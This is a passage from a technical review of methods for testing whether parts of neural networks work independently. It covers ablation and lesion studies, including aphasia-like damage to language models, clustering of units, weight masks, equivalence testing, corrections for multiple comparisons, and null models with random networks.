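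Removing the remainder lowered both accuracies by about 0.15. The two subspaces are selective, but neither task runs on its own subspace alone.

For the pair of unrelated tasks in the 11-task networks, the index was as follows:

| Level | Tanh networks | Softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotations | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| General linear maps | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The researchers chose neurons by how much more their activity varied in one task than in the other. In the tanh networks, 30% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task, yet removing neurons chosen this way produced no double dissociation. A learned search for better sets of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Greater variation in one task is therefore poor evidence that removing those neurons will impair that task and spare the other.

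In the softplus networks, searching over general maps gave a slightly lower index than searching over rotations. General maps include rotations, so a perfect search for the highest index would have scored at least as high with them. A low score can therefore also mean that the search missed a better split.

### Retrieval is not damage

Saha and colleagues also studied image and language models. They trained maps to separate an image's content from its artistic style, and a sentence's meaning from its grammar, then checked which other images or sentences were closest to a given one in each subspace. They did not damage any behaviour in these models.

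In the image model Swin Base, the nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as those in the content subspace. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When the map could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1. In GPT-2 XL, general maps scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), counting only the nearest sentence. Maps that could only reorder neurons scored 0 on both.

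These results show where information is available, but a network may not use it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion with an *R*² of 0.77, and another did so for colour with 0.76, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. The abstract overstates the image and language results by describing them as dissociation under ablation. The discussion lists tests of behaviour as a next step.

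### Whether the search creates the separation

A flexible map might produce the separation it reports. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 random maps for each motion-and-colour network, with the same amounts of stretching as the learned map | Average index 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned maps |
| Maps trained on shuffled answers in the same networks | Average index 0.010 |
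| Two tasks that both compare stimuli, one of them after a delay | Highest index 0.052 |
| Two tasks that both compare stimuli, one of them with a distracting input | Highest index 0.048 |
| Maps trained to separate a drawn digit's exact image from its category | No double dissociation |

The overlapping tasks are the most convincing control, because the search had real tasks to learn and still failed to separate them. The random maps are a weaker control, because a random subspace may contain little that either task needs, and removing it may then do too little damage for any dissociation to appear.

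The choice of settings probably inflates the results somewhat. The figures of 0.47 and 0.70 for general maps match the highest values across the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that the researchers tried. During training, they also saved the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy, as estimated offline. But the scores for overlapping tasks also came from the best setting and stayed near zero, so selection does not explain the main result.

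Another weakness of general maps is that removing a subspace after applying one can lengthen the activation vector and push the network into an unusual state, whereas removing one after a rotation can only shorten the vector. Limiting the condition number restricts this effect, but some maps in the image experiments still reached condition numbers of around 10,000, although the separation also appeared with much lower ones. The rotation result of 0.37 is therefore safer evidence than the general-map result of 0.47. In the motion and colour networks, rotations scored near zero at every subspace size, so the evidence there depends entirely on general maps and their controls.

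### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, reproduced the pattern of the two reading patients in an artificial network that had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The network converted letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. A direct pathway produced a first version of the meaning from the letters, and a clean-up pathway then corrected it. Both kinds of word used both pathways.

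In Plaut and Shallice's network, damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more, while milder damage to it affected both about equally. Plaut and Shallice explain this by the number of features in each word's meaning. Concrete words had more features than abstract words and so activated the clean-up units more strongly, while reading abstract words depended more on the direct pathway. The network could therefore still read many concrete words when the direct pathway failed, and many abstract words when the clean-up pathway failed.

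Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a disagreement about the word "module", since the two pathways do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems right, but it concedes the main point. A double dissociation shows that two functions depend on two parts to different degrees, but not that each part serves only one function. Chater likewise argues that double dissociation is not a general principle for discovering modules, although even a single dissociation can rule out models that cannot reproduce it.

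Bullinaria also reports a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones in a fully distributed network under global damage. How fast each kind of item failed depended on whether he removed units or connections. A tester who uses one kind of damage for part A and another for part B could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in function.

These objections matter less for an auditor who only wants to remove one behaviour and keep another, since that requires small side effects, whatever the parts are called. A positive index does not guarantee small side effects. Intended drops of 0.5 and 0.4 with side effects of 0.3 would give an index of 0.1, but few people would say that such damage spares the other function.

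### Lesions that imitate aphasia

In 2026, several groups looked for selective damage in language models by imitating aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but often makes little sense.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one weight matrix in one layer. Another language model checked the damaged models' outputs for 21 symptoms.

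Damage to MLP layers caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and damage to attention did so in 56.8%. MLP damage more often made text vague, repetitive or off-topic, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the sound structure of words. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the matrix was completely zeroed. The difference is probably real because it recurred in all three model families, but it is small, and both kinds of damage were broad, with neither sparing a function.

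In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. After 25% damage to one type of MLP matrix in several layers at once, repetition loops appeared in 41% of responses, compared with about 2% for one type of attention matrix. This comparison covers only one symptom, so it does not show that either lesion impaired one function and spared another. Because symptoms appeared once the damage covered several layers, a small lesion that causes no symptoms may just be too small.

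*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish types of aphasia from healthy speech and from the gibberish that broken models often produce. Their method removes each attention head on its own and ranks the heads by how much the output resembles a target type of aphasia. It then removes heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5, and restores any heads whose removal was unnecessary.

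The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, speaking task and target, including 11 of 14 for Broca's aphasia and 13 of 14 for Wernicke's. An earlier method, guided by similarity to patients' transcripts, succeeded in 2 of 42. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. These results are good evidence that removing a chosen set of heads can produce a particular pattern of failure. But the search optimises for that pattern and does not require the lesion to spare anything. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped substantially, which is evidence against separate modules for the functions each type impairs.

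*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary model, OLMo, with OLMoE, whose MLP layers each contain 64 smaller networks called experts. A router chooses eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of the models on transcripts from people with each type of aphasia and noted which components mattered most in that training. They then disabled growing numbers of these components in the original models.

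Disabling the targeted components caused more systematic, aphasia-like decline than disabling the same number of random ones, and the effects were more localised in OLMoE. An architecture with built-in divisions may therefore make selective damage easier. However, components that matter in training may also matter for language in general, in which case removing them would do more harm than removing random ones. A fairer comparison would use random lesions that cause equal overall damage.

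### Steps of a sound test

1. Match the difficulty of the two behaviours. Choose test items with similar logit margins in the intact model, because two sets of questions can both have 100% accuracy while one is much closer to failure. Avoid items so easy or so hard that damage cannot change the score.
2. Choose the parts on one set of prompts and test them on another. This includes choosing the level (neurons, rotations or general maps), the subspace size and any limit on stretching.
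3. Damage both parts in the same way at several strengths, such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and plot a dose-response curve for each behaviour. Compare side effects at strengths that impair the intended behaviours equally. The evidence is strongest if the spared behaviour stays level while the other one fails. If both decline at different speeds, one may simply be more fragile.
4. Check all four of Sternberg's findings against a tolerance fixed in advance. Report the four changes in performance separately as well as the index.
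5. Measure a third behaviour, such as the fluency of ordinary text, to detect general damage.
6. Repeat the search with shuffled labels and with two behaviours that are known to overlap, and compare each lesion with random ones that do equal damage. If the overlapping behaviours also separate, the method is too flexible to support the claim.

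## Dividing a network into groups of units

Tests for selective damage need candidate parts. When nobody has proposed any, as is often the case, a tester can search for them by dividing the network's units into groups. There are about 10⁴³ ways to split the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in two, so every search relies on a score that is quick to compute. The score can measure the units' connections, their activity, their effect on the output or how well a group performs a task by itself. Different scores can produce different groups for the same network.

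### Cutting the graph of weights

The oldest approach treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. For a group of neurons *X*, let cut(*X*) be the total strength of the links that leave the group. Let vol(*X*), the volume, be the sum of every neuron's links, so that links inside the group count twice. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into groups is

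n-cut = Σ cut(*Xᵢ*)/vol(*Xᵢ*), summed over the groups.

A low n-cut means strong links inside groups and weak ones between them. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with these link strengths:

| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input *x*₁ | 4 | 1 |
| Input *x*₂ | 0 | 4 |
| Output *y*₁ | 4 | 0 |
| Output *y*₂ | 1 | 4 |

The natural division is {*x*₁, *h*₁, *y*₁} and {*x*₂, *h*₂, *y*₂}. Two links of strength 1 connect the groups, so each group has a cut of 2. The first group's volume is 5 + 9 + 4 = 18, and the second group's is also 18. The n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18, or about 0.22. Separating *y*₁ from everything else would give an n-cut of 4/4 + 4/32, or about 1.13. Dividing by volume therefore makes the search less likely to split off single neurons.

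Finding the lowest n-cut exactly is too slow for large networks, so Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) approximated it with spectral clustering in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. This method computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, uses them to give each neuron a set of coordinates, and then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

A few large weights can produce a low n-cut by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the clustering. In the six-neuron example, the weights can be arranged in 144 distinct ways. None has an n-cut below 0.22, but 24 match it, so the p-value is 24/144, or about 0.17. The example looks modular, but its n-cut is not unusual for a network with those weights.

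Filan and colleagues divided the units of each real network into 12 groups. Six large image classifiers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results that depended on the training method. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, often made networks more clusterable than their shuffles. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found no such effect in networks trained on random data they could not learn, so the clusters seem to come from learning.

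Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters reflect separate computations by training networks on pairs of digit images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to add the two digits, which it could do by processing each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. The networks trained to add were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but their n-cuts were not lower. This weakly supports a link between clusters and function, but does not show what any particular cluster does.

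The n-cut can also change even if the network's function stays the same. If the hidden neurons in the example are ReLUs without biases, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. Doing this to *h*₁, and the reverse to *h*₂, lowers the n-cut from 0.22 to 0.005.

### Grouping units by what drives them or what they affect

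Clustering by function groups units by how similarly they behave rather than by their weights. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared two kinds of similarity measure. Upstream measures compare how units respond to the inputs, while downstream measures compare how changing the units affects the output or the training loss.

Upstream and downstream clustering can disagree completely. Suppose units 1 and 2 respond to colour, while units 3 and 4 respond to shape. Units 1 and 3 affect only the first output, and units 2 and 4 affect only the second. Upstream clustering gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while downstream clustering gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

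Lange and colleagues found a milder version of this in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used eight measures of similarity between units and, for each, searched for the division with the highest Q, the graph score for structural modularity, calculated from similarities instead of connections. The upstream measures mostly gave similar groupings, as did the downstream ones, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Much of this pattern was already present in untrained networks.

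An auditor who wants to remove a behaviour needs downstream groups. One downstream measure uses second derivatives of the loss, which show how two units interact, so it comes closest to the additive claim. But it averages the derivatives over inputs before taking the absolute value, so two units that interact positively on half the inputs and negatively on the rest can appear unrelated.

Dropout raised the modularity score Q more than any other training method that Lange and colleagues tried, the opposite of what they had expected. The number of clusters hardly changed, and they concluded that dropout had made units within a cluster behave like copies of each other. A high Q can therefore come from redundancy. Redundancy also makes the effects of damaging units harder to interpret, because the remaining units can compensate (self-repair).

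### Learning which weights a task needs

An experimenter can use a weight mask to look for the weights in a trained network that carry out a chosen sub-task. The experimenter freezes the network, gives every weight a score, and trains only the scores so that the network performs the sub-task using just the highest-scoring weights, with the rest set to zero. Repeating this for a second sub-task gives a second set of weights to compare with the first.

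In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber introduced this use of masks and found that common networks fail to reuse modules. When a task needs the same operation in two places, the network tends to learn it twice, in different weights. Separate masks can therefore identify two copies of the same function as well as different functions.

Béna and Goodman applied masks to their two-digit networks, keeping 5% of the weights for each digit and counting how many came from the group that received that digit. A powerful search can find a mask that works even on random, untrained weights, so a successful mask alone may not reveal anything about the trained network. They therefore also masked untrained networks, and the masks on trained networks performed substantially better. A successful mask shows that the selected weights are enough for the task, but not that the task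 fails without them.

### Networks whose parts are known

The best check on a clustering method is a network whose correct division is known in advance. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, generated data from three independent networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. They merged the data and trained one network on it, with 45 units per layer and a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Their method, which groups units in the same layer that have similar connections to the layers before and after, recovered the three original networks.

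They then made the original networks depend on each other by linking whole groups of units, such as the inputs of one network and the hidden units of another. The method still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven of the 12 possible links, and began to fail at eight.

This result suggests that the method works well for finding groups but poorly as a test of independence. With seven links between them, the three networks were no longer independent, since the added weights were drawn from the same distribution as the original ones. The method still reported three distinct groups because the units in each group continued to have similar connections.

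In *Neural Sculpting* (2023), Patil, Michael and Dovrolis trained networks on Boolean functions built from simpler sub-functions, some with separate inputs. Ordinary training did not reproduce these sub-functions as separate parts of the network's structure. Clustering could recover them only when the researchers repeatedly removed units and connections during training. Failing to find clusters in an ordinarily trained network is therefore weak evidence that the task has no separable parts.

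### Training a network to form clusters

If ordinary training does not produce clear clusters, developers can reward them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, defined clusterability as

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters)/(sum of all squared weights).

With *k* equal clusters and no structure, *C* averages 1/*k*. Spectral clustering of an ordinary image classifier into two groups gave a *C* of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The researchers then assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily and trained new networks to minimise the usual loss minus a multiple of *C*. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly, and every part of it became completely clusterable.

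Switching off all clusters but one tests whether that cluster is sufficient for a task, and switching off only that cluster tests whether it is necessary. In an image classifier with four clusters, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. The sub-network needed for each label was also smaller than in the ordinary network, where it had 61% more parameters on average.

The results for a language model are less convincing. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with four clusters in its MLP layers. About 1% of samples needed all four clusters, compared with about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. But for many samples, three of the four clusters could each produce the right answer alone. This suggests that the clusters are interchangeable rather than specialized, or that the answers depend mostly on the rest of the model.

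*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that rewarding clusterability lowers accuracy and fails to produce modules with meaningful roles. The disagreement with Golechha and colleagues may come partly from the tests. Golechha and colleagues measured accuracy after ablation on images from ten categories, while Rossigneux and Haroun used 100 categories and measured how much the most active module revealed about an image's category.

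Their alternative leaves the weights unconstrained and makes modules compete. For each image, only the module with the strongest activity stays on, and an extra term in the loss keeps the same module from being selected every time. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and related categories shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. When all the modules stayed on during training, they still specialised but depended on one another, so a module that responds to its own kind of input may not be able to work alone.

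### A map of the connections between attention heads

These methods mostly suit small networks with simple layers. In a transformer, heads in distant layers can communicate through the residual stream, so a graph of adjacent layers misses most of the possible connections. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection from the weights alone. If *W* is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream and *R* is the matrix through which a later one reads from it, their coupling is

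*C* = ‖*RW*‖/(‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The coupling is high when the writer puts its output in the directions that the reader uses most. If the two had random orientations, *C*² would average 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so chance corresponds to a coupling of about 0.036.

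Random orientation was too weak a baseline, since nearly half of the connections between heads in GPT-2 small were at least two standard deviations above it. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same type that spanned the same number of layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, with an expected false-discovery rate of at most 5%. A standard algorithm that searches for a high Q then divided most of the heads into five communities.

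One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Wang removed heads by fixing their signals at their averages, and used random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as controls.

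| Heads removed | Number | Copying ability lost | Lost with random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and rest | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The community clearly matters for copying, although Wang built it without measuring any behaviour. Removing the previous-token head and the other 24 heads separately reduces copying by 15.4 points in total, but removing them together reduces it by 72.9, an interaction of +57.5. These heads probably compensate for each other. The interaction between those 25 heads and the five induction heads has the opposite sign, at 94.7 − 72.9 − 60.8 = −39.0. Some overlap was unavoidable, since the two separate losses add up to more than the whole ability.

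These results don't show that the community is a copying module. The model's predictions of ordinary text also got worse, by 0.51 nats (the unit of the training loss) per token. The community also includes only two of the three name movers from the John-and-Mary task, so it splits a group of heads known to do the same job. Wang tested only this community because its function was already known. Wang also notes that the map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given prompt.

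The controls were less clear in some other models:

| Model | Heads in community | Community removed | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
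| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

The GPT-Neo result is not evidence for the community, because removing random heads does almost as much damage as removing the community's heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that half the heads in the layer-matched control sets had to come from it. The other control supports the grouping, but the community contains 43% of the model's heads, so identifying it narrows the search very little.

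### A contract for splitting a classifier

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set out conditions that a division must meet before it counts as a success. They split a classifier into one component per class, using learned masks that keep or remove whole neurons or channels. Each component scores its own class, and the highest score decides the answer. Their contract has two conditions:

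- Agreement: the combined components must give a different answer from the original on no more than 10% of inputs near a decision boundary.
- Separation: no two components may have an overlap above 0.5, and each must be at least 30% smaller than the original. Overlap is the number of units in both components divided by the number in either.

A decision boundary is where a small change to the input would change the predicted class. Lee and colleagues use the 20% of inputs with the smallest logit margins to approximate those near a boundary. Average accuracy can hide changes in predictions near a boundary, because most inputs are easy and keep the same predicted class even in a badly altered model.

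They tested a small version of BERT, a language transformer, on two text-classification tasks, DBPedia (14 classes) and AG News (four classes).

| Task and method | Disagreement (limit 0.10) | Highest overlap (limit 0.50) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned masks | 0.052 | 0.363 | Pass |
| AG News, learned masks | 0.213 | 0.395 | Fail |
| DBPedia, removing individual weights with Wanda, a pruning method | 0.010 | 0.994 | Fail |

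The Wanda result shows why the contract needs both conditions. The components reproduced the original network's answers almost perfectly, but only because they were nearly identical to one another.

Two vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed the agreement condition when the masks removed whole units. Masks on individual weights could restore agreement, but then the components overlapped too much. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers keep information about different classes in separate parts, while vision models spread it out. The evidence for this broad conclusion is one pass in two language tests and results on a single set of images. They acknowledge that the two text tasks differ in several ways, so it is unclear why only one passed.

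The separation condition also rules out only near-copies, and components can meet it without being more separate than chance. Each DBPedia component kept half of the units. Two random halves share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three-quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The highest overlap in the successful case was 0.363, so that pair shared slightly more units than random halves would. An ablation is still needed to show that damage to one class would spare the others, because passing the contract does not establish this.

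### Why clusters and independence can come apart

Béna and Goodman showed with weakly specialised networks that structural clusters do not guarantee independent functions. A few connections can carry a lot of information, and a graph score counts connections without measuring how much information they carry.

A network can also compute independent functions without having clusters. For example, the network that stores *a* + *b* in one neuron and *a* − *b* in another can compute two completely independent functions. If *a* and *b* are both its inputs and its outputs, each input connects equally strongly to both hidden neurons, and each hidden neuron connects equally strongly to both outputs. No division into two groups has an n-cut below 1, compared with 0.22 in the earlier example. Clustering the neurons would therefore find no modules, although a search over subspaces could find them.

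Clustering is therefore useful mainly for proposing modules, which a tester then has to check by ablation.

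## Telling independence from a test that is too weak

When an ablation experiment detects no interaction between two candidate modules, the modules may be independent, or the experiment may be too small to detect their interaction. Claiming independence therefore requires a test that passes only if the data rule out a large interaction.

### Two one-sided tests

An experiment can rule out effects larger than a chosen size, but it can't show that an effect is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester fixes a margin *m* in advance and tests two null hypotheses, that the effect is at least *m* and that it is at most −*m*. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect lies between −*m* and *m*.

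Suppose a tester applies the four-run test to 100 independent prompts, and the interactions have a mean of 0.02 logits and a standard deviation of 1 logit. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, is 1/√100 = 0.1 logits. The mean is 0.2 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.84.

With a margin of 0.2, the mean is 1.8 standard errors below the upper limit (p = 0.036) and 2.2 above the lower one (p = 0.014). Both tests succeed, so the data support the claim "smaller than 0.2". With a margin of 0.1, the p-values are 0.21 and 0.12, so the data do not support "smaller than 0.1".

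The equivalence test can also be done with a 90% confidence interval, which is computed by a method that captures the true value in 90% of repeated experiments. The test succeeds when the whole interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.1, or about −0.14 to 0.18.

An ordinary test and an equivalence test can agree or disagree, as these examples with a margin of 0.2 show:

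| Mean interaction | Standard error | Evidence that it differs from zero | Evidence that it is smaller than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | No | No |

The third row describes a real but negligible interaction, which a large experiment can easily detect. In the fourth row, the data are inconclusive, and an ordinary test alone cannot distinguish this case from the first. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

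### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can determine the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they routed tokens to experts. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

The study also included a different type of router as a control that should fail the test. Its loss was 0.033 lower than the best other model's (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). The control fails at a margin of 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the study's widest margin, which is therefore too lenient to detect this difference.

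When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens recommends using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. This is a poor rule for a safety audit because a smaller experiment would allow a wider margin. An auditor can instead base the margin on how the interaction might change the network's behavior. If every harmful request in the test set clears the threshold for refusal by at least 1 logit, an interaction of 0.2 logits cannot reverse a refusal by itself.

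*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. In the worked example, this is 0.02 + 0.1645, or about 0.18. Readers still have to decide whether that is small enough for their purposes.

Researchers often don't set a numerical margin before testing. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

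### Interactions that cancel

The claim "smaller than 0.2" is about the mean interaction. If the interactions in the example follow a normal distribution, about 84% of prompts have an interaction larger than 0.2 in absolute value. If the experiment reads logits and uses fixed replacement values, repeating a run gives the same result, so this variation between prompts is not measurement noise. The parts interact on most prompts, but the interactions cancel on average.

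Singh found the same kind of cancellation in two compressed versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B. Their accuracies on 1,000 mathematics questions differed by only 0.58 percentage points. But 9.1% of answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse.

To claim independence, one should therefore bound the typical size of the interaction as well as its mean. One measure of typical size is the root-mean-square, which is about 1 in the example, five times the margin. The swap test also avoids cancellation across prompts because it averages *D*² rather than *D*.

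### How many prompts a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is usually defined as the smallest effect that an ordinary test at the 5% level detects with 80% power. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28 in the example. If the true mean interaction were 0.2, the test would detect it only about half the time.

If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

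*n* = ((1.645 + 1.28) × standard deviation/*m*)²

prompts. With a standard deviation of 1, this is about 215 prompts for a margin of 0.2 and 857 for a margin of 0.1. The tester with 100 prompts was therefore lucky. Even with a true interaction of zero, the experiment had only a 28% chance of supporting "smaller than 0.2". It could never have supported "smaller than 0.1", because its 90% interval is 0.33 wide and would have to fit into a range of 0.2.

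Singh's version of this formula has 0.84 instead of 1.28. When the true difference is zero, this gives 60% power rather than the intended 80%, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. The numbers of questions Singh requires should therefore be about 39% higher.

Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a single effect. Suppose each condition uses its own *n* prompts, and the margin has variance σ² across prompts. A single effect is the difference between two averages, so its variance is 2σ²/*n*. An interaction combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/*n*. Detecting an interaction of the same size as the single effect therefore takes twice as many prompts per condition. Halving the interaction's size quadruples that number, to eight times as many. Since an interaction also involves four conditions instead of two, the total number of runs is then 16 times as large.

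Using the same prompts in every condition usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts produce high margins under every ablation, and subtracting one run from another removes these differences between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons whenever possible. In Singh's data on compressed models, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a factor of about four. For interactions, the reduction depends on how much the four-run result varies from prompt to prompt, which a small pilot experiment can measure.

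### Testing thousands of pairs

If none of the 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small interacted on average, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 515 false alarms. There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving about 0.000005 here. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm at or below 5%.
- Holm gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10,296, the next with 0.05/10,295 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.
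- Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05*k*/10,296, and reports the first *k* pairs. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which may not hold for pairs that share a head.

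The correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, therefore applies it to all pairs of models rather than to a subset chosen for the report.

These corrections prevent false claims of interaction, but they also make real interactions easier to miss. With 100 prompts, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum detectable effect in the example from 0.28 to about 0.54. If a tester applies a strict correction, finds no interaction and claims independence, they have gained support for that claim by weakening the test.

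Equivalence tests on the pairs avoid this problem. To claim that every pair is within the margin, a tester needs all 10,296 tests to pass, so each test can use the 5% level without correction. With a margin of 0.2, about 875 prompts would give at least an 80% chance of all the tests passing if every true interaction were zero. A tester who instead lists only the pairs that pass needs a correction, because each pair at or beyond the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing.

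### What random networks can show

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and reviews work in which standard methods produced plausible explanations, including circuits and sparse features, for networks with random weights.

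The proposed remedy is a null model, a version of the network that lacks the structure in question. The tester applies the whole method to *B* randomised versions and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as well)/(*B* + 1).

With 20 versions the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

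*The Dead Salmons* used this test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies.

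The sentiment result is not statistically significant, but that does not show that training added nothing. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and calling it negligible would require an equivalence test.

A third experiment shows why the choice of null model matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. This time the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, information already in the trained embeddings would have seemed to come from the layers.

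A claim about modules has several possible null models, each suited to a different question:

| What the tester randomises | Question |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Does the result depend on training? |
| The weights of some layers | Does it depend on what those layers learned? |
| The orientation of the activations | Does it depend on particular neurons? |
| The task labels | Would the search find a split for meaningless tasks? |
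| The choice of components | Are these components special within the trained network? |

A network with random weights is a weak comparison for a claim about refusal, because it cannot refuse anything. Random sets of components from the trained network, matched for layer and overall damage, are a better comparison.

Null models and larger samples cannot distinguish between explanations if the experiment's interventions would give the same results under each. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the output when the other is set to zero. An experimenter can show that both units affect the output by setting each to 1 in turn while the input is 0.

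### When random heads seem to matter more

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared supposedly important heads with random ones in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of genes known to regulate each other, and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes would change when biologists suppressed a particular gene. Averaged over 280 suppressed genes, the intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

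| Heads removed | Drop in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 top-ranked | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| 20 top-ranked | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 50 top-ranked | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
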